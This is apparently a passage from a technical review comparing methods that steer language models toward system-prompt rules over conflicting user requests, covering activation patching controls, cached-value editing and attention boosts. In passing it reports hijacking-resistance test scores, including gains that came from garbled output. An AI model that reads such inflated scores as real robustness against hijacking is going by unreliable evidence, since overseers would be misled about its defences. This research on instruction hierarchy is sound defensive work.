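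In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze attention in this way while steering Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. Holding every attention score at its unsteered level reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. They also ranked the connections that carried the effect. Almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys, and most led into values, MLPs or the final output.

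Luo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their analysis, holding attention approximately fixed largely suppressed steering. This is probably because they steer in query space, and a query can influence a head's output only through the attention weights. A vector added to the residual stream can also act through other routes. Neither result shows which route a "follow the system prompt" direction would take, but repeating the experiment with the vector Balp-Straffon and colleagues built could show this for that vector.

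Freezing gets harder once the model has written a few words. If the edited run has begun in English and the unedited run in French, nearly every activation differs, mostly because the texts differ. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by feeding the same response to the steered and unsteered models, then measuring only the positions where the two predicted different next words.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a finer method called path patching, which patches a single connection between two components without changing what the first component sends elsewhere. For V-Steer, a researcher could let the edited heads' new output reach the final score but keep it from all later layers. If compliance stayed at 83.5%, the effect would be direct, as direct logit attribution (DLA) assumes. If it fell back towards 6.8%, V-Steer would depend on what later layers compute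 from the edit.

### Sufficient and necessary

In the table above, the head favours English only when both the weights and the values change, so each change is necessary but neither is sufficient. By contrast, if two heads can each carry the English rule well enough to decide the answer, repairing either one is sufficient, but disabling only one doesn't change the answer.

Patching can go in either direction between a run that shows the behaviour, called clean, and a run that lacks it, called corrupted. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the activations they replace were necessary to maintain it.

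*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how much the choice between noising and denoising matters, using a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head in one layer passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring its output makes everything before it irrelevant.

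Nearly all the steering experiments on instruction conflicts test for sufficiency. Researchers start with a model that follows the user, change something, and observe that it now follows the system prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common error in interpreting such tests, which is to conclude that a component is the mechanism because changing it shifts the output. To show that certain heads are necessary for following the system prompt, researchers would start with prompts on which the model does follow it, disable those heads, and see whether it stops. There are few such prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, so Gemma-4-31B would be a better model for this test.

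Tests of necessity can also mislead, because later layers may compensate for the damage. Suppose a head contributes +2.0 to the score for English. When a researcher disables it, a later head receives the instruction by another route and contributes +2.0 instead of its usual +0.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so the disabled head looks a quarter as important as it was. *Causality is Key* warns, citing McGrath and colleagues (2023), that other pathways may be equally sufficient. Researchers can remove this error by holding the later heads at their original outputs while disabling the first one. The difference between the two measurements is the amount the later heads compensated.

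Disabling one component at a time has a similar weakness when several components share the work. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of a task that requires tracking a changing state. In one version, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of an edit to that state. In the other, disabling any single component removed at most 24%, but cutting four connections together removed 68.7%.

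### The best place to edit

If patching revealed where a model holds information, you would expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J knew. They added noise to the subject of each sentence until the model lost the fact, then restored the clean activations in a few layers at a time to see where the fact came back. Separately, they used ROME to overwrite the fact at different layers.

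The two results were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the overwriting worked, and adding the patching result raised that only to 94.8%. The patching result alone explained 1.6%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger patching effect were slightly harder to overwrite. These facts are stored in weights, and an instruction in a prompt may behave differently. Still, patching results can't identify a good place to edit, and a successful edit is correspondingly weak evidence of where the information was.

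The problem is even clearer in work on attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated a well-known experiment that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering the 16 of its 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the usual steering vectors, steering those 16 heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

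Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads they chose. Editing the selected heads now worked as well as tuning the output matrices of all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often did too. Of 24 randomly picked heads, five matched full tuning even when edited alone, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The first comparison had measured how well one method of making vectors suited each head, not what the heads contained.

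In instruction conflicts, the advantage of editing selected heads over random ones depends on both the heads and the edit. V-Steer multiplies existing values by 3.5 and 0.25, so it can work only in heads that already carry useful information from the system's rule. A different edit might work in heads where this multiplication fails.

### Edits that create an unnatural state

An edit along a single direction can also succeed by activating a pathway the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this happens when the direction combines two parts. One varies with the feature of interest but doesn't affect the output. The other would affect the output if it changed, but it normally stays constant.

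Two entries of a residual vector are enough for an example. Let the first entry be 1 when the model is about to follow the system prompt and −1 when it is about to follow the user, and suppose no later layer reads it. Let the second entry be 0 in both cases, though later layers would write English if it were large. A researcher patches along the diagonal $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the system-following run *a* = (1, 0) into the user-following run *b* = (−1, 0):

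$$b' = b + \big((a - b)\cdot u\big)\,u = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the model writes English. So the diagonal seems to encode whether the model follows the system prompt, although the model never used it for that.

Copying the whole vector would have exposed the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the second entry at 0 and the answer in French. If patching along one direction works but patching the full activation at the same place doesn't, the partial patch has probably created a state the model doesn't normally enter.

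Shih and colleagues compared copying natural activations with using a common kind of steering vector, which averages the outputs of selected heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested a Qwen model on converting verbs to the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. They gave each model a prompt with scrambled worked examples, then tried to restore the right answer. Copying the activation from an unscrambled prompt into one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying it into that layer and all the later ones. The steering vector gave 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was much longer than the typical difference between the two prompts' activations, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When scaled down to that typical length, it was about as ineffective as copying the activation into one layer. The researchers had picked settings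 where steering worked well, so the result is about how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds.

The same paper includes an edit that passes a much harder test. In the state-tracking task, the model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. Shih and colleagues changed the internal representation of a written state without changing the text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. Edits of the same rank in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, so the edit wasn't merely pushing the model towards one answer.

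An ordinary steering vector and the state edit would have looked much alike judged by their outputs. In one version of the task, the steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases. But it pointed in a different direction from the state edit (cosine similarity 0.254), and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the residual stream where the state edit worked.

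A researcher could run an equivalent test on a direction for "follow the system prompt" by keeping the vector fixed and changing the system prompt's rule from writing in English to writing in capital letters, then to staying within a word limit. If the vector makes the model follow the system prompt, the model should obey each new rule. A vector that made the model write in English whatever the rule would fail at the first change.

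### A set of controls

No single control rules out every false explanation. These eight controls take little work compared with developing a new method, and each can fail on its own.

| What to run | False explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Each edit alone, then the edits together | The gain credited to one edit came from another |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size changes the answer |
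| Equal numbers of random heads | The number of edited heads matters, and the choice doesn't |
| The boosted and suppressed spans swapped | The edit favours one kind of output whichever rule it strengthens |
| The user's conflicting text deleted | The internal edit does something that simply removing the text would not |
| Several strengths, from zero upwards | The result belongs to one lucky setting, or appears only as the text breaks down |
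| A coherence check on edited and unedited answers | Broken text passes the rule checker |
| Conflicts not used to build or tune the edit | The edit encodes the answers to particular conflicts |

Boosting both a rule's attention and its values by 3.5 multiplies its contribution by 12.25 before renormalisation, so the combined edit may do better just because it is stronger. The proper comparison is a single edit at 12.25. Score differences are also a better measure than compliance rates, since two edits that each bring compliance to 80% can't add up to 160%.

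A random direction can be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. A purely random direction might have made Qwen's vector look specific. The control should therefore include vectors built in the same way for unrelated tasks. When testing heads or connections, researchers can give the random control an advantage by making it larger. Cheng and colleagues tested random networks of connections twice the size of the one they had identified, and these recovered less than 10% of the steering effect.

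We learn little from swapping the spans if the model already obeys the user almost every time, because strengthening the user's rule can't make it obey much more often. It helps to swap the rules as well, so that the system asks for French and the user for English. Zeng and colleagues' reversal of the CEO's and intern's rules is a better test of this kind, because the model wasn't already following either rule almost every time.

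A dose-response curve is most useful alongside a measure of damage. Zeng and colleagues tried a range of strengths on Llama-3.1-8B with 30 examples per task. At one suppression setting, the model's score for resisting hijacking rose from 30.0% at the weakest boost to 90.0% at the strongest, while its score on a classification task fell from 95.0% to 26.7%. They attribute the apparent safety gain at high strengths to degenerate text, which counts as resisting the attack because it doesn't contain the attacker's words.

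For rules about language, another useful control is to start the unedited model's answer with the first word that the edit produces. The edit may only replace "Je" with "I", and that word may determine the language of the rest. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), whose experiments include Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, found a similar effect with steering vectors trained for the last layer. The vectors mainly made opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely, and simply starting the answer with those words gave about three quarters of the vectors' benefit. For V-Steer, the researcher would start the unedited model's answer with "I" and see how often it continued in English.

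### What V-Steer's head selection shows

Zeng and colleagues' comparison of head selections on Llama-3.1-8B has one of the more thorough sets of controls in this area. They tried the heads chosen by DLA, the heads DLA had not chosen (the complement), a random half, all heads, and a selection by a gradient-based score, which accounts for what later layers do with a head's output. The compliance figures below cover the short and long *Control Illusion* prompts in two layouts. An answer counts as collapsed if any sequence of five tokens occurs in it more than twice.

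| Heads edited | Short, plain (%) | Short, task repeated (%) | Long, plain (%) | Long, task repeated (%) | Collapsed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | not given |
| Complement | 5.4 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 0.38 |
| Random half | 58.6 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 0.35 |
| Chosen by DLA | 83.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.02 |
| Chosen by gradient | 83.8 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 0.02 |
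| All | 83.9 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 0.29 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that DLA finds the heads that cause the conflict. Whether the compliance figures support this depends on how many heads they selected using DLA, which the paper's text doesn't state.

The number matters because one flagged head is enough for V-Steer to edit a whole shared set of values. Llama-3.1-8B has 256 such sets for its 1,024 query heads, or four heads to a set. If each head had an even chance of a flag, independently of the others, V-Steer would edit

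$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = 0.9375$$

of the sets, or 240 of the 256. To leave half of them alone, it could flag only about 16% of heads.

*Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, an unreviewed web page, reports a count close to this chance level. It applied V-Steer to conversations in which the system prompt had changed partway through, and suppressed every turn older than the change. On Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer flagged 96.1% of the sets. Among individual query heads, the suppressed text outweighed the privileged text in 50.4% of cases. When the two spans were swapped, V-Steer still flagged 95.8% of the sets.

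Accurate scores could also produce this result, so the author's inference that the scores carry no real information is too strong. If half the heads truly favoured one span and half the other, any set with at least one head on each side would be flagged in both orders. The rule for shared values did remove nearly all the selectivity on these prompts. Raising the threshold so that V-Steer edited only the most lopsided heads removed the benefit too, and the outdated rule still won in 32 of 36 cases.

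These conversations differ from Zeng and colleagues' prompts, where each span is a single rule of about 5 to 20 tokens, so the 96% may not hold there. But four heads still share each set, so V-Steer probably edits a large majority of the model's values on *Control Illusion* as well, unless the flagged heads cluster in the same sets or few heads pass the margin.

If DLA does choose 94% of the sets, compliance could depend on how many values V-Steer edits, with the choice of heads hardly mattering. Editing 94% of the sets would naturally give nearly the same result as editing all of them (83.5% against 83.9%). Editing the complement, about 16 sets, would be much like not steering. Its 5.4% compliance on short prompts is within chance of the unsteered 6.8%, and it did slightly better than no steering on long ones. A random half would land in between because it edits half the sets. If DLA had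 chosen only half the sets, the same figures would be strong evidence for its selection, since a random half did 25 points worse. The agreement with the gradient method is ambiguous too, because any two methods that choose nearly all the sets will agree.

The collapse rates are harder to dismiss, because editing all heads instead of the chosen ones raised the rate about 14-fold. The two edits differ only in the sets that DLA left out, so if there were only a few of these, they had a large effect on the quality of the text. The selection therefore seems to matter for side effects, even if it barely matters for compliance.

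Few answers collapsed, though. The four settings together contain 4,800 prompts, and the published rates correspond to 1 collapsed answer for the chosen heads, 14 for all heads, 17 for the random half and 18 for the complement. If collapse were equally likely under both edits, a split as uneven as 1 to 14 would occur about once in 1,000 times, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Without a collapse rate for the unsteered model, it is also unclear whether editing the extra heads damages the text or editing the chosen ones prevents loops that would otherwise have occurred.

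Three additions to the table would settle the question. The first is the number of value sets that V-Steer edited in each condition. The second is several random selections of that same number of sets, to replace the random half. The third is a condition that edits all but a random few sets, leaving out as many as DLA does. If that last condition also collapsed once in 4,800 answers, DLA's scores would have contributed nothing.

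A comparison with deletion is still missing. As *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go* points out, an application that can locate the user's conflicting rule for V-Steer could leave it out instead. Geng and colleagues' results for a single rule with no conflict suggest what would happen on the short prompts. In the plain layout, V-Steer's compliance is 3 points above that baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, but 12 points below it on Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points below it on Llama-3.1-70B. Deletion would therefore probably do about as well on the smaller Llama and better on the other two. An edit does have practical advantages, because deleting text from a cached conversation means recomputing everything after it, and a model can't explain why it is declining a request that has been deleted.

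## Boosting the system prompt or suppressing the user: a disputed result

V-Steer multiplies the system span's cached values by 3.5 and the user span's by 0.25. Suppression is riskier because it also weakens any text in the user's span that the answer depends on. If the boost alone were enough, a developer could leave the user's message unchanged. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the boost matters more, but in an independent test it had no effect without suppression.

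### The evidence for the boost

Zeng and colleagues varied both the boost and suppression factors on Llama-3.1-8B, using 30 examples from each of nine IHEval tasks. They report that changing the suppression had a smaller effect, and infer that strengthening the system's span matters more than weakening the user's.

This sweep doesn't isolate the effect of either edit, because every setting combines the two. The paper describes a grid that multiplies the system's values by 1.5 to 4 and the user's by 0.75 down to 0. Its results table covers a different grid, from 2.5 to 5 for the system and from 0.5 down to −0.5 for the user, where a negative factor reverses the user's contribution. Neither grid includes a factor of 1 (a strength of zero), which would leave one of the spans unedited.

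Most of the nine tasks are also a poor test of suppression. In the three task conflicts, V-Steer boosted the user's contradictory instruction along with the rest of the final message. In the two safety tests, suppression barely changed the scores. For example, with the system's values multiplied by 3.25, the model scored 45.0% on resisting hijacking at all five suppression settings, which suggests that the suppression wasn't reaching the attack text. Stronger boosts raised the score for resisting hijacking, but apparently in part by garbling the model's output. Scores on the two tool tests were low throughout.

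The remaining two tests covered format rules. With the system's values multiplied by 2.75 and the user's by 0.5, the model scored 67.5% on single-turn prompts. Reducing the user's factor to zero raised the score to 90.4%, as did raising the system's factor to 4 while keeping the user's at 0.5. On multi-turn prompts, the first change raised the score from 65.2% to 75.9%, while the second raised it only to 66.4%. These figures are rough, with 30 examples per task, but they don't favour boosting the system prompt over suppressing the user.

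Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence by testing whole-message spans with less suppression than usual on the short *Control Illusion* prompts in the plain layout. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, presumably with the default boost, which the paper uses unless it states otherwise.

| System values | User values | System compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6.8 |
| × 3.5 | Unchanged | 42.5 |
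| × 3.5 | × 0.75 | 60.6 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.25 | 82.9 |

The boost alone adds 35.7 points, and suppression then adds another 40.4. The table has no row for suppression without the boost, which we would need to compare the two. If suppression alone scored 10%, the full method would depend heavily on the boost, whereas at 80% the boost would be nearly redundant, even though it works by itself.

### The evidence for suppression

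*Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, the unreviewed web page that also criticised V-Steer's choice of heads, reports a test of the missing combination. Its author boosted the current system prompt, which contains a new rule, and suppressed every turn from before that prompt last changed, including a user turn with an outdated rule. The test covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including four Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

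Six rules, six questions and ten models give 360 cases for each combination of factors. These are the percentages in which the current rule won:

| System values | User × 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.35 | × 0.25 | × 0.15 | × 0.1 | × 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 13 | 45 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| × 2.5 | 13 | 58 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| × 4 | 13 | 63 | 68 | 68 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

A fourfold boost alone left compliance at 13%. Halving the values of the older turns raised it to 45%, and doing both raised it to 63%. The author calls the boost "free and, alone, useless" and credits suppression with every point of compliance. But the boost adds 18 points once the older turns are halved. The difference between its effect with suppression and its effect without is the interaction between the two edits:

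$$(63 - 45) - (13 - 13) = 18$$

The boost matters less as suppression gets stronger. With the older turns at a twentieth of their normal values, it adds only 8 points.

A developer who looked only at the table's first column would therefore discard a useful edit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same risk in patching searches that restore one component at a time.

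### How two edits can work only together

The toy head shows how this can happen even if the edits don't affect each other. A positive total means "I" scores higher than "Je".

| Edit | System rule | User request | Total | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | −1.35 | −1.15 | Je |
| Boost only (× 3.5) | +0.70 | −1.35 | −0.65 | Je |
| Suppression only (× 0.25) | +0.20 | −0.3375 | −0.1375 | Je |
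| Both | +0.70 | −0.3375 | +0.3625 | I |

The boost raises the total by 0.50 and suppression raises it by 1.0125. Together they raise it by 1.5125, which is exactly the sum, so they don't interact in their effect on the total. They do appear to interact in a count of correct answers, because the answer changes only when the total crosses zero. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology, in which influences that add up in the strength of a memory appear to interact in the share of items people recall.

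The 18-point interaction doesn't show that the two edits combine in some special way inside the model. A threshold could explain it if, before suppression, almost no conversation was close enough to the threshold for the boost to change the answer. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that converting results to another scale can remove some interactions. Changing the scale couldn't remove this one, because the two 13% results would stay equal and 45% and 63% would stay different.

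The toy head doesn't fit the independent test in every respect, though. Let *S* and *U* be the sizes of the system's and user's contributions, and *m* and *k* the factors applied to them. If everything else is neutral, the system rule wins when

$$mS > kU, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{m}{k} > \frac{U}{S}$$

Boosting the system prompt fourfold corrected 13% of conversations in the test, while halving the user's values corrected 45%. The boost should have corrected every conversation that halving corrected, because only the ratio of the system prompt's factor to the user's factor matters, and that ratio is 4 for the boost and 2 for halving.

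One possible explanation is that the rest of the prompt also affects which rule the model follows. Suppose the current rule's own tokens contribute only +0.05, the outdated rule contributes −1.00, and everything else contributes +0.60, either because later tokens have stored the current rule's effect or because the model tends to behave that way anyway. The total is −0.35. Boosting the current rule's contribution fourfold raises the total only to −0.20, while halving the outdated rule's contribution raises it to +0.15. If everything else contributed +0.40 instead, the total would be −0.40 with the boost, −0.05 with suppression and +0.10 with both. A mixture of such conversations would produce the pattern in the test. Alternatively, later layers may not respond in proportion to changes in the values.

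### Facts lost with the outdated rule

The suppressed turns also contained a fact that the user had mentioned, such as an order number or the time a flight lands. The author stopped each model at the point in its answer where the fact was due, and checked whether the true word was still its first choice. There were 350 such checks for each combination of factors. These are the results with the fourfold boost:

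| Values of older turns | Current rule wins (%) | True word no longer first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 13 | 2 |
| × 0.5 | 63 | 4 |
| × 0.35 | 68 | 12 |
| × 0.25 | 68 | 29 |
| × 0.15 | 69 | 56 |
| × 0.1 | 69 | 69 |
| × 0.05 | 69 | 77 |

Between the mildest suppression and the strongest, losses rose from 4% to 77% while compliance rose only from 63% to 69%. On these figures, halving the values is better than suppressing them further. The boost contributed little to the losses, which also reached 77% without it. But in a control where the conversation never mentioned the fact, boosting alone led models to invent one.

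Facts may survive when their contribution is halved because nothing competes with them. The outdated rule conflicts with the system prompt, so halving the rule's contribution can be enough for the model to follow the system prompt instead. Nothing else in the conversation suggests a different order number, so the true one remains the model's top guess until its contribution is very small. The next-best guess then replaces it and is often plausible, as when a dog called Bagr became Bagel. A user would be less likely to notice an error like this than obvious nonsense.

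Suppression damages facts along with rules because it scales down the values of both by the same factor. Just before the first word of an answer, for example, one head in layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B gave 25% of its attention to a flight time and 2% to the outdated rule.

The author then exempted the fact from suppression by treating its message as one step newer, without changing its wording or its place in the conversation. At the strongest suppression, recall rose from 11% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 6% to 100% on Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 94% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The strength of the edit stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the losses in recall came from suppressing the fact's tokens.

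V-Steer usually suppresses only the conflicting rule in the user's message, which should protect facts elsewhere in the message. The version that suppresses the whole message lacks this protection, and Zeng and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions more at the default suppression strength than at a mild one.

### Why the studies may disagree

The most direct conflict is over the boost alone, which added 36 points in one study and nothing in the other.

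| | Zeng and colleagues, boost-only result | *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B | Ten models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, pooled |
| Conflict | System rule against a rule in the only user message | Current system rule against an outdated rule in an earlier user turn |
| Boosted span | Whole system message, which contains only the rule | Current system prompt |
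| Span suppressed in other settings | Whole user message | Every turn older than the last change to the system prompt |
| Boost | × 3.5 | × 2.5 and × 4 |
| Prompts per figure | 1,200 | 360 |
| Choice of each word | Random sampling | Always the most likely word |

The choice of models explains little of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the ten models, so a 36-point gain on it would have raised the pooled figure by 3.6 points, from 13% to about 17%, unless other models got worse. The strength of the boost doesn't explain the difference either, because the independent test used a boost at least as strong.

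Sampling could explain part of the disputed result. On *Control Illusion*, the program sampled words from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.6, which means it divided the scores by 0.6 before converting them to probabilities and drawing a word. If "I" and "Je" were the only options in the toy head, the boost would raise the probability of "I" from 13% to 25%. That gain is smaller than 36 points, but always taking the most likely word would hide it, because the output would still be "Je" every time.

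The prompts may matter more. The plain *Control Illusion* layout has a single user message after the system rule, while the independent test has two older user messages and the current question. More tokens can therefore absorb the rule's effect before the answer, and a boost applied after prefill doesn't change what they have stored. But the outdated rule can also act through later tokens, and halving its values still worked well. This explanation therefore works only if the outdated rule's effect depends more on its own entries than the current rule's does.

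A stronger boost might also work alone. Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts that larger attention boosts overcome stronger competing rules, and in the toy head a value boost works alone above a factor of 6.75. The independent test stopped at a factor of 4, so it doesn't rule out stronger boosts.

### A shared experiment

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would suit a joint test because both studies used them. A researcher would run the short *Control Illusion* prompts and the independent test's conversations through the same code, once editing only the exact spans of the two rules and once editing whole messages or turns. In the same heads throughout, the researcher would multiply the system's values by 1, 2, 3.5, 5 and 8 and the user's by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, testing all 25 combinations. The researcher would generate responses to each prompt both by sampling and by always choosing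 the most likely word.

Every prompt would also include an unrelated fact, inside the suppressed span in half the cases and outside it in the other half. The researcher would record compliance, coherence and recall of the fact separately for each model. For conflicts over language, where the first word indicates which rule the model is following, they would also record the difference between the model's scores for the openings that the two rules call for.

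Two further conditions would help show how much influence the user's rule still has after suppression. One deletes the rule and recomputes everything after it. The other removes only the rule's cached entries, a method that *KVEraser* reports can completely fail to erase text. The difference between their results would measure how much of the rule's influence later tokens carry.

If the boost alone works on *Control Illusion* but not on the conversations, each study's result holds for its own prompts. If it works on neither, the 42.5% result has failed to replicate. If it works on both, the independent test probably applied the boost differently.

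The score differences would also explain any interaction between the two edits. If, on each prompt, the gain from making both edits equals the sum of their separate gains, a threshold is enough to explain the interaction. If the joint gain is consistently larger, later layers must be combining the edits' effects.

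## The intervention points compared: strength, side effects and cost

A joint experiment on how to balance boosting and suppression would not settle whether a developer should edit cached values, shift attention, add a vector or rewrite the prompt. Percentages from separate papers are a poor guide to this choice, because even the unsteered scores of one model can differ widely between teams. Comparisons on the same model and tasks are more useful, provided that the researchers tuned every method fairly.

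### Cached values against attention weights

Zeng and colleagues made one of the fairer comparisons, tuning their attention method with the same procedure and budget as V-Steer. The method multiplies attention weights as PASTA does, but instead of searching for heads, it steers either those that DLA chose or all of them. It reached 58 to 79% system compliance on *Control Illusion*, below V-Steer in every setting, and its average on IHEval with Llama-3.1-8B was also lower.

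The gap is a little surprising, because with the same factors and query, the two edits give one head's output the same direction and differ only in the division by *Z*, the new total of the weights. For V-Steer's usual factors,

$$Z = 1 + 2.5A - 0.75B$$

where *A* is the head's weight on the system span and *B* its weight on the user span. In the toy head, *Z* is 0.79, so the attention edit is slightly stronger. In a head with *A* = 0.30 and *B* = 0.10, *Z* is 1.68, and the attention edit has only 60% of the value edit's strength. Attention steering therefore turns down the heads that already attend to the system rule, along with everything else those heads carry.

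This may account for part of the gap. V-Steer also changes every other head that shares values with a head DLA chose, which may account for more of the gap when attention steering uses only the chosen heads.

### Attention boosts against vectors and prompts

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with activation steering on their 15 tasks, in a set-up that favoured activation steering. They built steering vectors in five ways, including the difference of means, and tuned them under a shared protocol. For each task, they kept the kind of vector that did best on validation data. They report that InstABoost matched or beat the selected vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that it avoided the collapse in fluency that the vectors caused.

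InstABoost strengthens an instruction already in the prompt, so it starts from whatever the instruction achieves alone. On the persona tasks, for example, the boost added only 6.5 points to the plain instruction's score. A vector that replaces the text has to produce the whole effect. Comparing InstABoost with such a vector therefore partly compares written instructions with vectors, and the boost itself accounts for the smaller part of the difference.

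Among activation methods, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which sets a separate steering strength for each token, has the strongest evidence for matching a written instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that requires the model to work a given concept into its answers. On IFEval-style format and language instructions, it roughly matched prompting on two of four models and fell short on the other two, by almost 14 points on Gemma-2-9b.

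AxBench also leaves out most of what steering can damage. Its score combines three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept (*C*), relevance to the user's request (*I*) and fluency (*F*):

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer scores 1.5 if it is fully relevant but only hints at the concept (*C* = 1, *I* = 2), or if it expresses the concept clearly but barely addresses the request (*C* = 2, *I* = 1). A loss of knowledge or arithmetic ability doesn't affect the score.

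### A wider count of side effects

A broader evaluation appeared in October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including PSR, prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. Most methods had to express 500 concepts, with the same 144 example answers per concept as training data. The researchers ran each adjustable method at a range of strengths, and compared the steered model with the unsteered one on eleven measures:

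- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and instruction following
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The composite is the average of eleven losses, each divided by the range of its measure. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

Every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also had a larger composite loss. PSR's all-layer version still beat the prompt on AxBench's own score, so Heyman and Vandeputte's result held up on that measure. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12. In a separate test with 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, PSR gained 1.31 points of concept expression and lost 0.48 points of relevance, while the prompt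 gained 0.96 and lost 0.11.

These results show only that nothing beat the prompt on both counts at once. The prompt had only one strength setting, and PSR reached a level of expression that the prompt never did. To check that the result didn't depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. The prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models, and in 89% and 92% when they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures.

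Any advantage from tuning went to steering, since many of the steering methods were tried at 14 strengths. Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and 48% of the way through the larger one. A method that works best in the middle layers would therefore have been at a disadvantage on Gemma-2-2B.

Methods that learn their intervention by training generally had better trade-offs than those that take a direction from averages, but they could need more data. The difference of means reached much of its full effect with a few examples, though that effect was small. PSR needed more examples to approach its full effect.

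Side effects also grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The responses usually still expressed the concept, but for 11 of the 13 methods with a usable effect on Gemma-2-2B, relevance fell further than in English. For the difference of means, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points. A developer who tunes a vector on English prompts could therefore miss much of the loss of relevance in other languages.

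Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. When the researchers reversed the vector on a knowledge test, the gains disappeared or became losses. The gains therefore probably came from a link between the concept and the questions, rather than from small disturbances in general.

These tests measure how much damage a method does while adding a topic to an answer. None of them included a user who opposed the instruction, and none of the methods changed attention weights or rescaled cached values. Prompting's good result can't be assumed to hold when the user contradicts the system prompt, because many of the models discussed earlier ignore the system prompt in that case.

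### A reminder stored outside the conversation

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that combines features of prompting and cache editing. The method, called Memory Inception (MI), turns a written reminder into extra keys and values and adds them at a few layers, without putting the text in the conversation.

1. The model reads the reminder separately, and MI records the residual vectors at its tokens.
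2. MI converts these into keys and values with the model's own matrices. It stores the keys without their position rotation, so they work at any point in the conversation.
3. A calibration step finds the heads whose queries match the reminder better than an opposing text, and the layers where such heads are strongest.
4. During the answer, the chosen heads can attend to this memory bank as well as to the conversation.

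The method also changes how attention divides between the two. For the conversation and the bank alike, MI averages the exponentiated scores over the *M* tokens or slots instead of adding them up:

$$\beta = \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m}\Big) + c$$

Here $s_m$ is the score of slot *m* and *c* is an adjustable gain. A softmax over the *β* values then sets the shares. If the conversation has 980 tokens, the bank has 20 slots, and their average exponentiated scores are equal, ordinary attention would give the bank 2% of the weight. MI would give it 50%, even before any gain, and a longer conversation alone wouldn't reduce that share.

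MI is partly a strong attention boost. When it does better than a visible reminder, the cause may be the extra attention rather than the reminder's place in the cache. A visible reminder with boosted attention would be the natural control.

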